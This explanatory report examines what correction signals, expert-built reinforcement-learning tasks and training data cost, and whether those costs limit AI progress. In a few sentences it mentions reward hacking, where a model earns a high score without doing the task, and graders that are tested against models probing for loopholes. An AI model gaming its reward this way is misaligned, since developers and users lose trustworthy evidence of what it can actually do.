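# The Cost of High-Quality Training Data as a Limit on AI Progress

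## What is a correction signal, and why does AI training depend on cheap ones?

A correction signal is information, given during training, about how good an AI model's output was. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, contain billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, which start out random. The model then repeatedly produces output, and a training program uses the correction signal to adjust the parameters slightly so that better output becomes more likely. The signal may be the actual next word in a text, the result of a software test, or a grade from someone who knows the subject.

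Training has to repeat the loop millions or even trillions of times, so the price of each correction matters a great deal. Some corrections cost almost nothing, but others take an expert hours, and money and the supply of experts limit how many of those a model can learn from.

### The stages of training

Developers begin with pretraining. They feed large collections of text to a model with random parameters, and the model learns to predict each next word from the words before it, according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). (Strictly, it predicts tokens, which are words or fragments of words.) For the sentence "The capital of France is Paris", the model takes the first five words and assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true word, so it is about 0.7 if "Paris" got 0.5 and 4.6 if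 "Paris" got 0.01. The training program then adjusts the parameters to reduce the penalty.

In next-word prediction, nobody has to judge the model's answers, because whoever wrote the sentence already supplied the correction, usually years earlier and for reasons unrelated to AI. The remaining expenses are collecting and cleaning the text and running the computers. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually full account of these expenses for an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The larger version of Olmo 3 trained on 5.5 trillion tokens in about 44 days, first on 512 specialised chips and then on 1,024. At the paper's assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the computing would cost about $2 million, or roughly 36 cents per million next-word corrections.

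A model fresh from pretraining only continues text, so it treats an instruction as one more passage to complete (*From Tokens To Agents*, 2026, a guide for researchers). Developers therefore add further training stages, together called post-training. Verma's handbook for practitioners, *What Broke & Why* (2026), sorts these stages by what they teach: demonstrations teach form, preference comparisons teach taste, and tasks that a program can check teach judgment.

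A demonstration is a worked example of a task done well, and the model learns to imitate it. The training is still next-word prediction, but somebody has to write the text for the purpose, so each new demonstration takes as long as a competent person needs to do the task, plus the time to check it. Developers reduce this work where they can. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the technical paper on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes how annotators rewrote some of a model's reasoning in a more natural style, another model rewrote many more examples in the same way, and people checked the results. Olmo 3's developers gathered existing questions and had models write out the reasoning.

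Preference comparisons save time because judging a response is usually quicker than writing one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard method, in which the model generates several responses to one prompt and people pick the better ones. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to predict what people would pick. They use its scores to train the language model, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Each human comparison requires someone to read two answers, while the reward model needs only computing to produce a score, though that score is only a prediction of human judgement. The human comparisons are also limited, since "A is better than B" doesn't record how much better. For DeepSeek-R1, a model also made the comparisons. It judged each pair of answers four times, in randomised order to cancel any position bias, and the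 developers kept only the 66,000 pairs with a clear gap.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts tasks whose results software can check, and learns from the scores. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the attraction as replacing costly human labelling with automated checks, although, as the title suggests, the checks make mistakes. Someone has to devise each task and its check once. After that, each further correction takes only the computing time for another attempt and another run of the checker. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, wrote that this stage gave so much capability per dollar in 2025 that it absorbed computing power meant for pretraining.

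### One round of reinforcement learning

People in the industry use the terms "environment" and "task" loosely. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI companies and their suppliers for a newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, define an environment as the actions a model can take and the surroundings that determine what those actions do. For example, a copy of Airbnb's website in which the model can click and type is an environment. A task is an instruction plus a grader. In the Airbnb copy, the instruction might be to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a certain city on certain dates, and the grader would check the final answer. One imitation spreadsheet program can host hundreds of tasks, while a code repository often hosts only one. Most maths problems need no environment, because the model has no tools to use.

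DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a sibling of DeepSeek-R1 that learned by reinforcement learning without any demonstrations, makes a good worked example because DeepSeek published the settings. One round goes like this:

1. The training program draws 32 questions. Follow just one of them, a maths problem with its correct answer on file.
2. The model makes 16 attempts at the problem. It chooses its words partly at random, so the attempts differ.
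3. The grader compares each final answer with the one on file and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. (A smaller matter: the attempt also earns reward for putting its reasoning and its answer in the right format.) The grader takes no account of whether the reasoning was any good.
4. The training program compares the scores within the group of 16.
5. It then updates the parameters so that the words in above-average attempts become more likely and the words in below-average attempts less likely, with limits on how far one update can go.

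The comparison in the fourth step follows a short formula. If attempt *i* earns the reward *r*ᵢ, its "advantage" is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of spread. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts succeed, and ignore the format reward. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success gets +1.73 and each failure −0.58. Had 12 succeeded, each success would get only +0.58. A right answer to a problem the model usually fails therefore pushes the parameters harder than a right answer to one it usually solves.

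If all 16 attempts succeed or all 16 fail, every score equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The model then learns nothing about which approach was better, even though the computers have worked through 16 long attempts. *RePO* (2025), a paper on a variant of this method, points out that this happens most often when tasks are much too easy or much too hard.

DeepSeek ran 10,400 such rounds, which produced about 5.3 million scored attempts, none graded by a person. During training, the model's accuracy on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

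### What makes a signal good

With 5.3 million scores in a single run, it's easy to see why a signal should be cheap. It should also arrive quickly, since slow grading holds up the next update. It should rarely be wrong, because training reinforces whatever scored well, including lucky mistakes. It should be informative: a bare pass or fail on an attempt thousands of words long gives no hint of where the attempt went wrong. And it should be hard to game, so that a high score really means the model did the task. (When a model gets the score without doing the task, researchers speak of reward hacking.)

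*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, an essay on the AI researcher Jason Wei's website, gives a similar list: people agree on what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the check tracks quality closely, and scores come in degrees. From this the essay derives a "verifier's law", which says that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. "Proportional" is too strong, since nobody has measured verifiability on a scale. The evidence is also weaker than it looks. The essay points out that most AI benchmarks are easy to check and that models have solved most of them, but it adds that a hard-to-check benchmark would struggle to become popular, so there are few to compare with. Still, the law fits the mechanics of the round above very well as a rule of thumb about where training is easy.

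The essay also points out that people can make a task easier to check by doing some work in advance. Once a competition problem has an answer key, for example, checking any number of answers is trivial. The task still requires skilled labour, but only once rather than for every attempt.

Arithmetic provides a nearly ideal correction signal. A program can calculate 17 × 24 and check a model's answer in far less than a second, leaving no room for dispute and almost no room for cheating. The signal's one weakness is that it shows only whether the answer is right or wrong, though comparing answers within a group partly makes up for this.

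Tests provide a fairly good correction signal for software patches. DeepSeek's training data included 8,000 bug-fixing problems from real projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, each with a description of the fault, the faulty code and tests that a correct fix should pass. Running the tests costs little but takes time, and DeepSeek gave slow evaluation as the reason it had done little large-scale reinforcement learning on software engineering by January 2025. Test scores also miss some differences in quality. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass a task's tests even though some are better engineered than others.

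The original tests for thousands of programming-contest problems were not public, so DeepSeek had a model write programs to generate new ones. It then used correct contest submissions to throw out faulty tests, and incorrect submissions to find the tests that caught errors. The process was mostly automated, but the filtering relied on past submissions, already sorted into right and wrong, that DeepSeek did not have to pay anyone to produce.

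A strategy memo might advise a furniture maker to open shops in Poland. Whether the advice was good becomes clear only after a year or more, from sales figures that also depend on exchange rates and competitors. The company can't follow 16 different memos and compare the results. In a similar case from Wei's essay, anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, but finding out whether it benefits people takes years. Someone could grade the memo the day it is written, but experienced managers will disagree about it, and a grade given before the results are in partly rewards sounding convincing.

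Having qualified readers grade every attempt would also be prohibitively expensive at scale. If a reader needs one hour per memo, a single group of 16 attempts takes two working days to grade, and a run as long as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's would take 5.3 million hours, or about 2,700 people working full time for a year. Developers would instead use a reward model, or have another model score the memos against a rubric (a written list of criteria). Either signal would be wrong more often and easier to game. DeepSeek wrote that dependable reward models are hard to construct for tasks such as writing, and that where it had no reliable signal, it used human annotation to create demonstrations and ran reinforcement learning for only a few hundred steps.

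### Quantity, quality and coverage

People who say that AI is short of data can mean quite different things. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, distinguishes three shortages:

- A shortage of **quantity** means too little of a sort of data that developers already have, such as more encyclopedia articles, or more coding tasks at the same level of difficulty.
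- A shortage of **quality** means that the data covers the right skills but shows them done at too low a level. Step-by-step solutions to difficult maths problems, written by experts, would help with this.
- A shortage of **coverage** means that some knowledge or skill is missing from the data altogether. The essay's example is financial modelling in Excel, where a developer may have plenty of finished spreadsheets and no record of how anyone built them.

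Developers can sometimes fix quality cheaply by filtering out the worst of their data. Improving coverage costs more, because filtering can't supply missing material. Someone has to record people at work or build an environment in which a model can practise. For the strategy memo, the main problem is coverage. Finished memos exist in large numbers, but very few come with the discarded drafts, the reasoning behind them and a record of how the advice turned out.

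### The bottleneck claim

The argument that data costs limit AI progress is that once developers use up the corrections that are nearly free, further progress depends on corrections that require skilled labour, which doesn't get cheaper each year as computing does. Developers started with text that people had already written, then moved to problems that came with answer keys or tests, and both supplies are finite.

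Barber and Denain take a similar view, writing that creating tasks and environments has become "a key bottleneck" for improving models because computing power used on poor tasks is largely wasted. Their evidence comes mostly from interviews, and many of the interviewees sell environments for a living, so it seems right to allow for some self-interest. Forethought's essay, which doesn't have that problem, makes the related observation that today's methods for improving data quality mostly extract skill that already exists in experts' heads or in software that people have built.

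DeepSeek's paper seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It names hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computing power as the key to better reasoning, and plays down large-scale human annotation. But someone still has to supply the questions and the checker, which was easy for school mathematics and may not be for strategy memos. The two positions therefore differ mostly over how many other kinds of task are as easy as school mathematics.

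The claim also depends on three other assumptions. The first is that skills learned on tasks that are cheap to check, such as maths and code, do not carry over very well to tasks that are expensive to check. If they did, training on the cheap tasks would be enough. The second is that models cannot write and grade most of their own training tasks. The third is that models will continue to need far more corrections than a human apprentice to learn a skill. If any of these assumptions is badly wrong, the cost of expert labour will not matter much.

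Ngo (2020) raised an early form of the worry, before any of the commercial activity, in *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Ngo argued that people who forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with broad abilities comparable to a person's) paid too much attention to computing power and algorithms and too little to what the systems would train on. Ngo contrasted an "easy paths" hypothesis, in which many environments would push a capable enough learning system towards general intelligence, with a "hard paths" hypothesis, in which such environments are rare and most training produces narrow skill.

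Ngo leaned towards taking hard paths seriously, mainly because of the history of game-playing AI. Researchers had expected chess, Go and the video game StarCraft to require general intelligence, but each time they got a system that was good at the game and nothing else. Human evolution looks like a counterexample, since humans became capable of mathematics in an environment that nobody designed for that purpose. Ngo answered that only creatures that became intelligent can ask the question, so our own case can't show how often environments produce intelligence. Ngo also suggested, in a point close to today's worry about cost, that training an AI to produce new scientific theories might take thousands or millions of example theories, which would slow things down considerably even if it were feasible.

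In the discussion under *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development*, one commenter objected that environments were clearly not what limited AI progress at the time. Nobody had failed at Go because they lacked a good simulator. AI systems still played some old Atari games badly, so more games would not have helped. OpenAI's new text-prediction model, GPT-3, had not even been trained on all of its available text once. The commenter doubted that developers would ever have so much computing power that their main problem was finding hard enough tasks to use it on.

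Ngo granted that the claim was much weaker as a description of 2020, and said the post was mainly about the coming decades. But Ngo thought the objection missed the question of whether better environments would bring faster progress than the existing ones. To test this, Ngo proposed imagining that the field had 10,000 times as much computing power and algorithms from ten years in the future, and asking whether anyone would know what to train on to get much closer to AGI.

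The commenter seems to have been right about 2020 itself. Ngo also agreed that GPT-3's range of abilities had made the choice of environment look less important. But GPT-3 learned those abilities from ordinary text, where every correction was free, so its success is weak evidence about skills that the text doesn't contain.

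## What do training data and training tasks cost today?

In 2026, a simple preference comparison costs a dollar or two in wages, an expert-built task usually sells for $200 to $2,000, and a faithful copy of a complicated software product can cost $300,000. Most of these prices come from people in the industry rather than from contracts or financial accounts, so they are rough.

### A price ladder

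Wages are the best guide to the price of a comparison. The payroll company Deel found that 30% of AI trainers earned $15 to $20 an hour for annotation work in 2025, according to ITPro's *Global demand for this one AI role has skyrocketed 283%*. At those wages, a five-minute comparison costs $1.25 to $1.67. Specialists cost far more. Mercor, which recruits experts to train AI models, paid an average of $110 an hour in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour*, so a 15-minute comparison costs about $28. At the low end, an interviewee in WageIndicator's *Life After Meta*, an article on data workers in Kenya, had seen a platform offer 30 cents for 1,000 tiny tasks.

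The best source on the cost of reinforcement learning tasks is a survey that Barber and Denain published in January 2026. They interviewed nine people by phone or video and got written answers from nine more. Several put the usual price of a task at $200 to $2,000. One founder said $20,000 was rare but possible, and that figure came up for especially complex software engineering tasks. The price covers an instruction, a grader, and the work of checking that the task is possible and that a model can't cheat its way to a high score.

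The software around the tasks is a separate cost. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Kourabi and Patel (2026) put the price of a simple website copy at about $20,000. Suppliers hire overseas developers to imitate a site such as DoorDash, and models practise clicking through the copy. OpenAI has bought hundreds of these, for a total of only a few million dollars (300 copies would cost $6 million). Barber and Denain also give the $20,000 figure, but they took it from SemiAnalysis, so it isn't independent evidence. Their figure of about $300,000 for a high-quality copy of a product like Slack, the workplace messaging program, comes from a single interviewee.

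A developer can spread these sums over many tasks. A $20,000 website that hosts 200 tasks adds $100 to the cost of each, and a $300,000 product that hosts 500 adds $600. The developer can also use the same copy to train later models.

Some suppliers have started to buy records of real work. Micro1, a competitor of Mercor, pays $100,000 to $2 million for the internal data of one mid-sized company, according to Inc. Russia, which cites Business Insider. The recruitment firm VanHack sold it its Google files, Slack messages and customer-management data. Such archives might fill some of the gaps in coverage. Micro1 plans to spend $1 billion on them within a year, enough to buy the data of 500 to 10,000 companies at those prices.

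| What the buyer gets | Price | Date | Source | What the price includes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference comparison by a generalist | $1.25–$1.67 | 2025 | Calculated from pay in ITPro | Five minutes of wages, without the supplier's margin |
| Preference comparison by a specialist | About $28 | October 2026 | Calculated from pay in EconoTimes | Fifteen minutes of wages, without the supplier's margin |
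| Expert-built task | $200–$2,000 | January 2026 | Barber and Denain | Instruction and grader |
| Unusually complex software task | Up to $20,000, rarely | January 2026 | Barber and Denain | Instruction and grader |
| Simple copy of a website | About $20,000 | January 2026 | Kourabi and Patel | One-time purchase of the copy, which the buyer can reuse |
| Faithful copy of a complex product | About $300,000 | January 2026 | Barber and Denain | The simulated software |
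| Internal data of a mid-sized company | $100,000–$2 million | About 2026 | Inc. Russia | Micro1's payment to the company, before processing and resale |

The terms of sale can affect a task's price as much as the work does. Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that an exclusive deal costs four to five times as much as one that lets the supplier sell the same material to other AI companies. That premium makes sense if the supplier could otherwise have found four or five customers. A task's price can therefore be a poor guide to what it cost to make, and some of the spread between $200 and $2,000 may come from the terms of sale.

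Contracts often run to six or seven figures per quarter. At $1,000 per task, a $400,000 contract would buy 400 tasks, far fewer than the 8,000 bug-fixing problems that DeepSeek drew from GitHub. But a supplier of accounting or legal tasks has no similar source and has to create everything from scratch.

### Quality control limits supply

Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly disagreed that a shortage of doctors and lawyers would hold back the supply of expert tasks. One founder said that "finding the experts isn't that hard" and that the main difficulty was managing them and checking their work. Another said that the company's revenue was limited only by how hard it was to make more tasks at the quality customers required.

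Checking is hard for several reasons. Contractors may secretly have a language model write the task, in which case the buyer pays expert rates for something it could have generated itself. Graders rarely work the first time, and each needs many rounds of testing against models that look for loopholes. If no model solves a task, someone has to find out whether it is difficult or broken, for instance by asking a second expert to solve it without seeing the answer. The person overseeing this work needs to know the subject and have a good sense of what current models can do, and a researcher at a smaller AI company said such people are not easy to find.

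Shoddy work is also common. A researcher at an AI lab complained that many suppliers use AI to generate buggy website imitations that are useless for training. The complaint is somewhat credible because it comes from a buyer rather than a supplier.

The industry's fragmentation probably doesn't help. Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 companies selling environments, nearly all with fewer than 20 employees and one to three customers. Each has to develop its own checking methods. Anthropic buys from more than a dozen such companies and advises some of them on how to build environments. Kourabi and Patel believe it also requires suppliers to use particular software frameworks in most subjects.

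Experts are available in large numbers. Handshake AI, another recruiter, put 3,000 to 4,000 contractors on one project to build tasks for more than 400 job titles, from soil scientist to commercial pilot, according to PYMNTS's *Your Daily Life Is Now a Data Product*. It paid them $50 to $500 an hour. So an AI company that doubles its budget can probably hire twice as many experts within weeks, but it can't double the number of good reviewers nearly as fast.

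### What experts earn

Most of the price of expert data pays for the experts' time. The research firm Sacra estimates that contractors receive 60–70% of Mercor's gross revenue. If they get two-thirds, an expert who earns $110 an hour costs the AI company about $165. At that rate, $200 buys a little over one hour and $2,000 buys about 12, and those hours must cover both writing and checking.

Advertised rates vary enormously. The overall median on 5 December 2026 was $50 an hour, across 3,262 rates on 49 platforms, according to AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* also compares the median rate that each platform advertised in a given field, as of 4 December:

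- **Programmers and other IT workers:** from $30 an hour on the lowest-paying platform to $110 on the highest.
- **Doctors and nurses:** from $37 to $180.
- **Lawyers:** from $20 to $141.

Mercor has offered generalists $50 an hour to look for errors in AI search results, according to CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs*. Some listings for specialists offer well above the medians. In October 2026, recruiters advertised up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys and $120 for software engineers, and CBS News found a psychiatry listing at up to $350.

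Location explains part of the spread, since some platforms recruit mostly in poorer countries. But even among jobs open to US residents, the best-paying platform typically advertised more than four times the pay of the worst-paying one for the same kind of work. Listings for a "doctor" or "lawyer" also cover both routine checking and the design of difficult cases, so two listings with the same title may have little else in common.

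Workers often report earning much less than advertised. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the labour groups AWU-CWA and TechEquity, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States between April and July 2025 and found a median wage of $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. The advertisements may still be accurate, because the survey included many people who rate search results or moderate content. It also recruited through social media and worker networks, so respondents may be unhappier than average. Deel's figures cover a broader group and also suggest that well-paid specialists are a minority. In 2025, 19% of trainers earned $50 to $75 an hour, and only 6% earned more than $100.

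Hourly rates also leave out unpaid hours. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 66% of workers spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30% got any pay for that time. Someone who works 29 paid hours at $15 and waits another eight without pay averages less than $12 an hour. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* reports that contractors for Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, said their training and meetings were mostly unpaid too.

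Specialists have the same problem. bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a communications expert who billed 20 hours a week until the project tripled its workforce. Over the last two weeks she billed three hours in total. Mercor's own numbers suggest her case was not unusual. In February 2026 the company was paying out more than $1 million a day and working with tens of thousands of experts, according to Gold's CNN report, *This doctor is training AI to do her job*. At about $105 an hour, the average CBS News quotes, $1 million buys roughly 9,500 hours, or a full working day for about 1,200 people. Most of Mercor's experts must therefore have had little or no paid work on a typical day.

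This arrangement keeps data cheaper for AI companies because workers are not paid for idle time, but it may not last. Scale AI agreed in April 2026 to pay $12.5 million to settle claims that included unpaid waiting, bianet reports. If suppliers had to employ their experts on regular terms, the same task would cost more.

### How much the industry spends

Estimates of the total run from under $1 billion to $17 billion, mostly because they count different things.

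More figures are public for Mercor than for its competitors. Its chief executive, Brendan Foody, announced on 10 November 2026 that the company had reached $3 billion in annualised gross revenue, as reported in NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each*. Foody calculated this by multiplying the latest month's sales, $250 million, by 12. Mercor's gross revenue for the first half of 2026 was $614 million, according to company documents described in The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. The two figures are compatible because sales were growing so fast, but adding up annualised figures would overstate what customers spent during the year.

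Gross revenue is everything customers pay, including the 60–70% that Mercor passes on to contractors. If Mercor keeps the rest, $3 billion gross corresponds to $0.9–1.2 billion net. The gross figure is the right one for measuring the cost of data because experts' pay is part of that cost. About 91% of Mercor's gross revenue in the first half of 2026 came from companies that make foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots.

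Older revenue figures for its main competitors are less certain. Surge AI told staff that it had more than $1 billion in revenue in 2024, against $870 million at Scale AI, according to Ben's Bites' *A look at Scale AI rival Surge AI*, which summarises a report in The Information. Sacra's *Surge AI* gives a reasonably close figure for Surge, $1.2 billion in annualised revenue in 2024. But Kourabi and Patel put Scale's 2024 revenue above $1.4 billion, about 60% more than the $870 million figure.

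willdepue, in *A Stargate for Data*, an essay that calls for far more data collection, puts total spending across all suppliers at roughly $7 billion a year. The essay gives no breakdown, but refers to a rumour that Mercor's revenue was $2 billion, which suggests a date around the middle of 2026. The total seems plausible. Mercor and Surge together would account for about $3 billion of it, leaving $4 billion for Scale, Handshake, Turing, Micro1 and dozens of smaller companies. Time magazine's 2025 estimate of about $1 billion a year for each major AI company, which Lu (2025), in *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models*, quotes, also points to a total of several billion dollars. Chinese companies add less. The six largest spend about $500 million a year with American suppliers, according to a Forbes report summarised in the newsletter Roko's Basilisk, though Forbes got that number from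 two people who sell data.

The $7 billion leaves out work that AI companies do themselves. OpenAI is building an in-house data team to avoid suppliers' margins, and xAI has hired its own tutors from the start, according to Kourabi and Patel. If in-house work costs half as much as the suppliers' total sales, overall spending passes $10 billion.

The $17 billion figure comes from an analyst at the data provider PitchBook, whom Gold quotes as estimating the industry to be "worth at least $17 billion". This is an estimate of the industry's value, so it shouldn't be compared with yearly spending. It's also hard to see how the analyst arrived at it, since Meta's investment in June 2025 had valued Scale AI alone at about $29 billion. The market research firm Grand View Research, quoted by Lu, separately forecasts that yearly sales of data collection and labelling will reach $17 billion in 2030,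 up from $3.77 billion in 2024. Another research firm, Gartner, put spending on data for AI at less than $1 billion for the past year, Inc. Russia reports. Surge alone probably passed that in 2024, so Gartner must be counting something narrower.

The best estimate for payments to suppliers in mid-2026 is therefore around $7 billion a year, give or take a few billion. Those payments have very likely grown since then, given that Mercor's monthly sales rose by about half between June and November.

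### Data spending and compute spending

AI companies spend far more on computing power than on training data. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion in 2026 on computing for research and development, roughly double the year before. All the world's AI companies together pay data suppliers a little more than a third of that amount. The closest figure for a single company's data spending comes from The Information, which reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. That was a plan, at a smaller company, and it didn't cover other kinds of data. Even so, spending on environments would have to be many times higher to rival spending on computing.

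For an individual task, however, buying the task and training on it cost similar amounts. Mechanize, a company that builds environments, estimates that a model uses about $2,400 of computing on each task during training, somewhat more than the task usually costs to buy. The company-wide totals differ so much because spending on research computing also covers pretraining and large numbers of experiments.

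If data is a bottleneck, its total cost isn't the reason. A company with $19 billion for computing could add another $1 billion of data for about 5% more. AI companies may not have done so because suppliers can't turn the extra money into good tasks quickly enough, as Barber and Denain's interviewees describe. Or the companies may have decided that more data at the current quality isn't worth buying. Mercor's growth is some evidence against the second explanation, since customers who saw little value in extra data probably wouldn't have more than doubled their spending within a year. But spending could also grow this fast from a low base while buyers are still finding out how much data they need.

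### What the free text would have cost

All these prices are for data made or sold for training, but developers got most of their pretraining text free. In *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, Kandpal and Raffel (2025) estimated what developers would have had to pay people to write it.

They used a method called replacement cost, which values a thing by what it would take to make an equally useful one from scratch. They kept the calculation deliberately simple and low. A writer produces 30 words a minute, which is ordinary typing speed with no time to think, and earns $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. The cost of a dataset of *W* words is then

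$$\text{cost} = \frac{W}{30 \times 60} \times \$3.85$$

or about a fifth of a cent per word. A novel of 70,000 words would cost $150. The paper itself would have taken two hours to write at that speed, and a footnote admits that it took considerably longer.

Kandpal and Raffel applied the formula to 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024 and compared the results with estimates of what the models cost to train. For every model, the estimated cost of the text was at least ten times that of the training. The ratio was about 300 for OpenAI's GPT-4 and about 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3, the base model for DeepSeek-R1. The gap is also large for Olmo 3, whose 5.5 trillion tokens are about 4 trillion words, at three-quarters of a word per token. Typing them would cost nearly $9 billion, compared with roughly $2 million for computing.

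The true labour cost was surely higher. The formula values the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at $85,560, but its publisher invested $32 million in the fifteenth edition before printing, nearly 400 times as much. The formula does overvalue a lot of web text, because it prices spam, boilerplate and idle chat that nobody would pay to recreate at the same rate per word as a textbook. But that overvaluation would have to be huge to offset an undervaluation of several hundred times.

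Still, nobody pays this replacement value, because copying an existing text costs almost nothing. Some large owners, including publishers such as Wiley and platforms such as Reddit, are paid under licensing agreements, but their fees depend on copyright law and bargaining power, and hardly at all on how long the text took to write. Kandpal and Raffel know of no payments to the people who wrote ordinary web text. They argue that these people should be paid, which is a claim about fairness rather than about the market.

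Developers also would not pay the full amount even if the law required payment. For three of the ten organisations that Kandpal and Raffel examined, the bill would exceed a year's revenue. At such prices, a developer would buy much less text, choose it far more carefully and put more effort into learning from each page. The estimate assumes that it would still buy the same trillions of words.

The calculation is more useful for fields where people rarely write their reasoning down, so there is little free text. Suppose a developer commissioned a pretraining-sized collection of expert reasoning in such a field. At Mercor's average of $110 an hour and the same impossible typing speed, each word would cost about six cents. A billion words would cost $61 million, which a large AI company could easily afford. A trillion words, only a quarter of what Olmo 3 trained on, would cost $61 billion, more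 than three times OpenAI's projected spending on research computing for 2026. Developers therefore can't repeat in such fields what they did with the web. They have to buy material that teaches more per hour of expert work, such as tasks with reusable graders.

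## How does the cost rise as tasks become longer and harder?

The expert hours needed to create a task depend mostly on how long the task takes to do. Someone who writes an eight-hour accounting exercise has to prepare a day's worth of records and work out a correct solution, and a reviewer has to follow all of it. As a first approximation, cost therefore grows in proportion to length. Some parts of the cost grow more slowly, but rejected drafts can make the total grow much faster.

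### A formula for the cost of one task

The cost of one usable task is

$$\text{cost} = \frac{h_a w_a + h_r w_r + e}{s}$$

where *h*ₐ and *w*ₐ are the author's hours and hourly wage, *h*ᵣ and *w*ᵣ are the same for the reviewers, *e* is the task's share of the cost of its environment, and *s* is the share of drafts that survive checking. Dividing by *s* makes the good tasks pay for the rejects. If half the drafts fail, a developer pays for two drafts to get one task.

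The two cases below are illustrations, and their hours and survival rates are round guesses. Both assume that everyone earns $105 an hour and that each task's share of the environment cost is $100, as it would be for a $20,000 website copy that hosts 200 tasks.

| | Half-hour task | Eight-hour task | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time needed to do the task | 0.5 hours | 8 hours | 16 times |
| Author's hours | 1 | 12 | 12 times |
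| Reviewers' hours | 0.5 (two reviews of 15 minutes) | 8 (two reviews of 4 hours) | 16 times |
| Wages | $157.50 | $2,100 | 13 times |
| Environment share | $100 | $100 | None |
| Drafts that survive | 80% | 50% | |
| Cost of a usable task | About $320 | $4,400 | 14 times |

The cost per hour of task length falls a little, from about $640 to $550. This is partly because the environment share stays the same, and partly because some of the author's work, such as learning the required format, takes about as long for either task.

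The survival rate has the opposite effect. If 80% of the long drafts survived, the eight-hour task would cost $2,750, less than nine times as much as the short one. If 25% survived, it would cost $8,800, or 27 times as much as the short one. A longer task may also need a more elaborate environment. If a $300,000 copy of a product hosted 500 tasks, each task's share would be $600, and the eight-hour task would cost $5,400.

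These figures exclude the supplier's margin. If contractors receive two-thirds of what customers pay, the two tasks would sell for about $420 and $6,500. The second price is far above the usual market range, so most tasks on sale probably involve much less than a day's work.

The 50% survival rate may be too high. Suppose each half hour of a task independently had a 20% chance of containing a fatal flaw. An eight-hour task has 16 half hours, so only 0.8¹⁶, or about 3%, of drafts would survive, and each usable task would cost about $78,000. The rate can be near 50% only if authors make fewer mistakes per hour on long tasks or fix most of the mistakes they make.

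### Published figures on authors and reviewers

The most detailed labour figures come from benchmarks, which are sets of tasks for comparing models. A benchmark task has the same parts as a training task, but its builders usually check it more carefully, so a training task probably takes less labour to build.

Short expert questions are the easiest to price. The Information describes a company that paid at least 300 people $100 an hour to answer questions that took about two hours each, so each answer cost about $200 before anyone checked it. For one question, biology PhDs had to compare laboratory methods for testing many DNA variants at once and recommend one for a budget under $50,000.

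FrontierMath is Epoch AI's benchmark of original maths problems, mostly at university and research level. Job advertisements offered $300 to $1,000 per problem, according to flying buttress, a commenter on LessWrong. At $105 an hour, that pays for three to ten hours of work. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* puts the time to solve a typical problem at several hours, and the hardest at several days. So the pay roughly matches the time a specialist would need to solve a typical problem, as the formula would suggest, but people who wrote the hardest ones would have been poorly paid. The commenter estimated that the whole benchmark cost $400,000 to $2 million, assuming about 1,000 problems. The first three tiers had only 300, so total payments for them probably came to between $90,000 and $300,000.

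Tasks drawn from office work are longer. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,320 tasks that OpenAI commissioned from experts in 44 occupations. The tasks take 8.6 hours on average, with a median of four hours. The paper doesn't report how many hours the experts spent writing them, but the number may be fairly low because they built the tasks from real work products. Each task went through an average of five reviews.

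The time each review took is also unknown, but the time experts spent judging answers gives a rough estimate. On the 220 tasks OpenAI released publicly, experts needed an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to judge a model's attempt at it. Five reviews at that speed would take about nine hours, close to the eight in the worked case, and would cost about $950. This may be too high, since reading a task may well be quicker than judging an answer to it.

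Grading is also expensive when experts have to do it. For GDPval, OpenAI collected three attempts per task from each model and had three experts grade each attempt, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison took more than an hour, so at $105 an hour, grading a single model would cost over $200,000. The formula counts only the cost of making a task, so it badly understates the total cost of tasks that people have to grade.

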